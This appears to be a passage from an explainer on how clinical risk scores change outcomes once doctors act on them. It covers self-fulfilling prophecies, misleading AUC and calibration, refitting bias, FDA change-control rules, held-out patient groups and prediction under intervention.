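Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described prognostic models as victims of their own success, because the better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears. If doctors treat every patient with a score of 30% and the treatment prevents every case, the observed rate will be zero and the score will look completely wrong.

A score can also stay accurate while it harms patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital used to give radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it now treats only patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although their tumours respond to it better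 than slow-growing ones do.

Suppose 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive with or without radiotherapy, while 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. If the two groups are equally large, the new policy raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70 because it widens the gap between their survival rates.

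A risk score's measured performance can fall when doctors use it to treat high-risk patients. Suppose two equally large groups have heart attack risks of 30% and 10%, and doctors using a new score give the first group a drug that halves its risk. The score's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, so a hospital that judged the score by its AUC might withdraw it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret such changes in AUC when there are two groups of patients and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Only one group's treatment then changes, so the old policy and the direction of the change in AUC are enough to tell whether patients ended up better or worse off. The rule doesn't cover the usual situation, in which doctors already treated some patients and not others.

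Scores can also be judged by their calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients with a score of 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has no effect on outcomes, either because it didn't change anyone's treatment or because it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. The limit of 0.667 in the linear example is consistent with this, because that score is calibrated for patients under current care but not for untreated ones.

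Refitting makes the radiotherapy problem worse. The new score would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 30% chance of survival instead of 50%, which seems to justify withholding treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least 10%. The transplant patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because none of them receive ECMO.

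### Evidence and regulation

There is little direct evidence of this loop in scores that hospitals use. A study reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) used intensive care data to simulate the use of models that predict kidney injury and death. In the simulations, using a model could impair its own later performance and that of other models. This is plausible because a treatment prompted by one score can also change the outcome that another score predicts.

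Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues cite a sepsis score that increasingly overestimated risk during the COVID-19 pandemic. Either successful treatment or changes in the patients could cause this. Liley and colleagues point out that data on original features and outcomes alone generally can't distinguish the two explanations. The distinction matters because refitting corrects for a change in the patients but introduces bias if the cause was treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* considers how to detect a real decline in a tool's performance when treatment also affects outcomes. The hardest case it considers is when other changes in care, such as new guidelines, also affect who gets treated.

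Regulators are making it easier to update AI-enabled devices. The US Food and Drug Administration issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Under such a plan, a manufacturer can make agreed changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan has to describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

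Whether this prevents the bias depends on how manufacturers validate their updates. In the linear example, the original score predicts 30% for patients whose actual risk under treatment is 15%. A test on those patients' records would reject the original score and approve the refitted one, which predicts 15%. Once doctors used the refitted score, the risk would rise to 22.5%.

Liley and colleagues called an earlier version of the American approach potentially seriously flawed for this reason. Both they and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe the European Union as treating each updated score as a new product, which is slower but gives someone a chance to notice the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that American and European regulators' monitoring plans concentrate on predictive accuracy. Reporting standards have a similar gap. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline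 for publishing prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance.

### Recording the treatment

Including recorded treatment in the regression doesn't solve the problem in the linear example if doctors follow the score exactly, because the amount of treatment is then proportional to x.

Doctors who depart from the score create some variation in treatment among patients with the same score, but they usually have a reason. Suppose 100 patients all have a score of 30%. Half look frail and have an untreated risk of 40%, while the other half have an untreated risk of 20%. If doctors treat only the frail patients, an analyst who relied on the untreated ones would estimate the whole group's untreated risk at 20% instead of 30%. For this reason, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against fitting a new score to patients who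 received a score but no treatment.

A randomised trial of the treatment can supply the missing information. For example, aspirin reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' formulas multiply a woman's risk by 0.37 if she takes aspirin. (They write that aspirin reduces the risk "to" 63%, but their formulas reduce it *by* 63%.) If 2% of treated women develop pre-eclampsia, their untreated risk would be 0.02/0.37, or 5.4%. The standard error they give for aspirin's effect is 0.09, so the untreated risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 10%. The correction also assumes that women in the trial responded to aspirin as these patients do.

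Liley and colleagues suggest measuring patients' features again after treatment. If doctors receive scores in January and adjust medication, the analyst can record the new medication in February and use it to predict admissions over the rest of the year. This costs more and works only if the treatment acts through features the analyst measures. It also assumes that a feature lowered by treatment carries the same risk as one that was low to begin with.

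### Holding out some patients

Another remedy is to calculate no score for a randomly chosen group of patients, whose doctors treat them according to ordinary practice. The analyst fits the new score to this group alone. In the linear example, the regression then gives β regardless of the other patients' scores, provided the group's care adds no treatment beyond what βx already reflects.

The held-out patients lose the benefit of the score. If n of N patients are held out, the total expected cost is

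k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to n held-out patients. A larger group gives a more accurate score but leaves more patients without one.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate the best size of the held-out group for a pre-eclampsia score that is refitted every five years, in a population with 400,000 pregnancies over that time. They assume that the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk take aspirin. Their two methods give group sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, both about 3% of pregnancies. The expected number of cases is almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little.

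These figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm to the held-out women. The paper gives two values for the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. Depending on which is right, the held-out women would have about 17 or 32 more cases than if they had received scores. Among the other women, the score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases compared with ordinary practice.

Small health systems face a harder choice because they may need to hold out a larger share of their patients. If a score's mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best size for the held-out group grows only like √N, so a hospital with 4,000 pregnancies over the same period would need to hold out about 1,000 women, a quarter of the total.

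Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding out patients can be more ethical than the alternatives, because it limits the harm to a small group instead of giving everyone an inaccurate score. They prove that, with suitable group sizes and update schedules, the total harm grows like N^(2/3), but that it grows in proportion to N if developers either leave the score unchanged or refit it to treated patients. The proof assumes that true risks keep drifting and that harm is proportional to the score's squared error. They accept that a held-out group is unsuitable where even one patient going without a score would be unacceptable. It is easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where going without a score does little harm.

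Doctors can also undermine the method if they learn how the score works and apply that knowledge to held-out patients. Assigning whole practices or teams to work without the score reduces this risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, for testing whether a score helps patients. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would find that patients with fast-growing tumours have a survival rate of 50% in hospitals without the score and 30% in those with it, a harm that the AUC does not show. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

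### Predicting risk with and without treatment

Doctors can't tell from a single risk estimate how much a patient would gain from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore favour prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome under each available treatment. For radiotherapy, the model would predict 70% survival for slow-growing tumours with or without treatment, and for fast-growing tumours 50% with treatment and 30% without. Doctors would then treat the patients with fast-growing tumours, whom the original score excluded.

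This approach needs either large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Suppose frailty isn't recorded, and treatment lowers the frail patients' risk from 40% to 20%. Treated and untreated patients then have the same outcomes, so the model estimates that treatment has no effect.

A strict cut-off can help if doctors follow it. If they treat everyone with a score above 20%, a sudden drop in the outcome rate at that score measures the effect of treatment for patients near the cut-off, much as the jump in rewards did for the news site. It doesn't show the effect for patients with much higher scores.

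Liley and colleagues suggest specifying the treatment for each score, for example by telling doctors to stop a certain drug when the risk exceeds 50%. The analyst then knows how doctors responded and can adjust the rule to make the best use of the budget. But doctors lose some discretion, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that in the United Kingdom a score that prescribes treatment counts as a medical device. Many British scores avoid this classification by only providing information, so the analyst has to work out how doctors used it.
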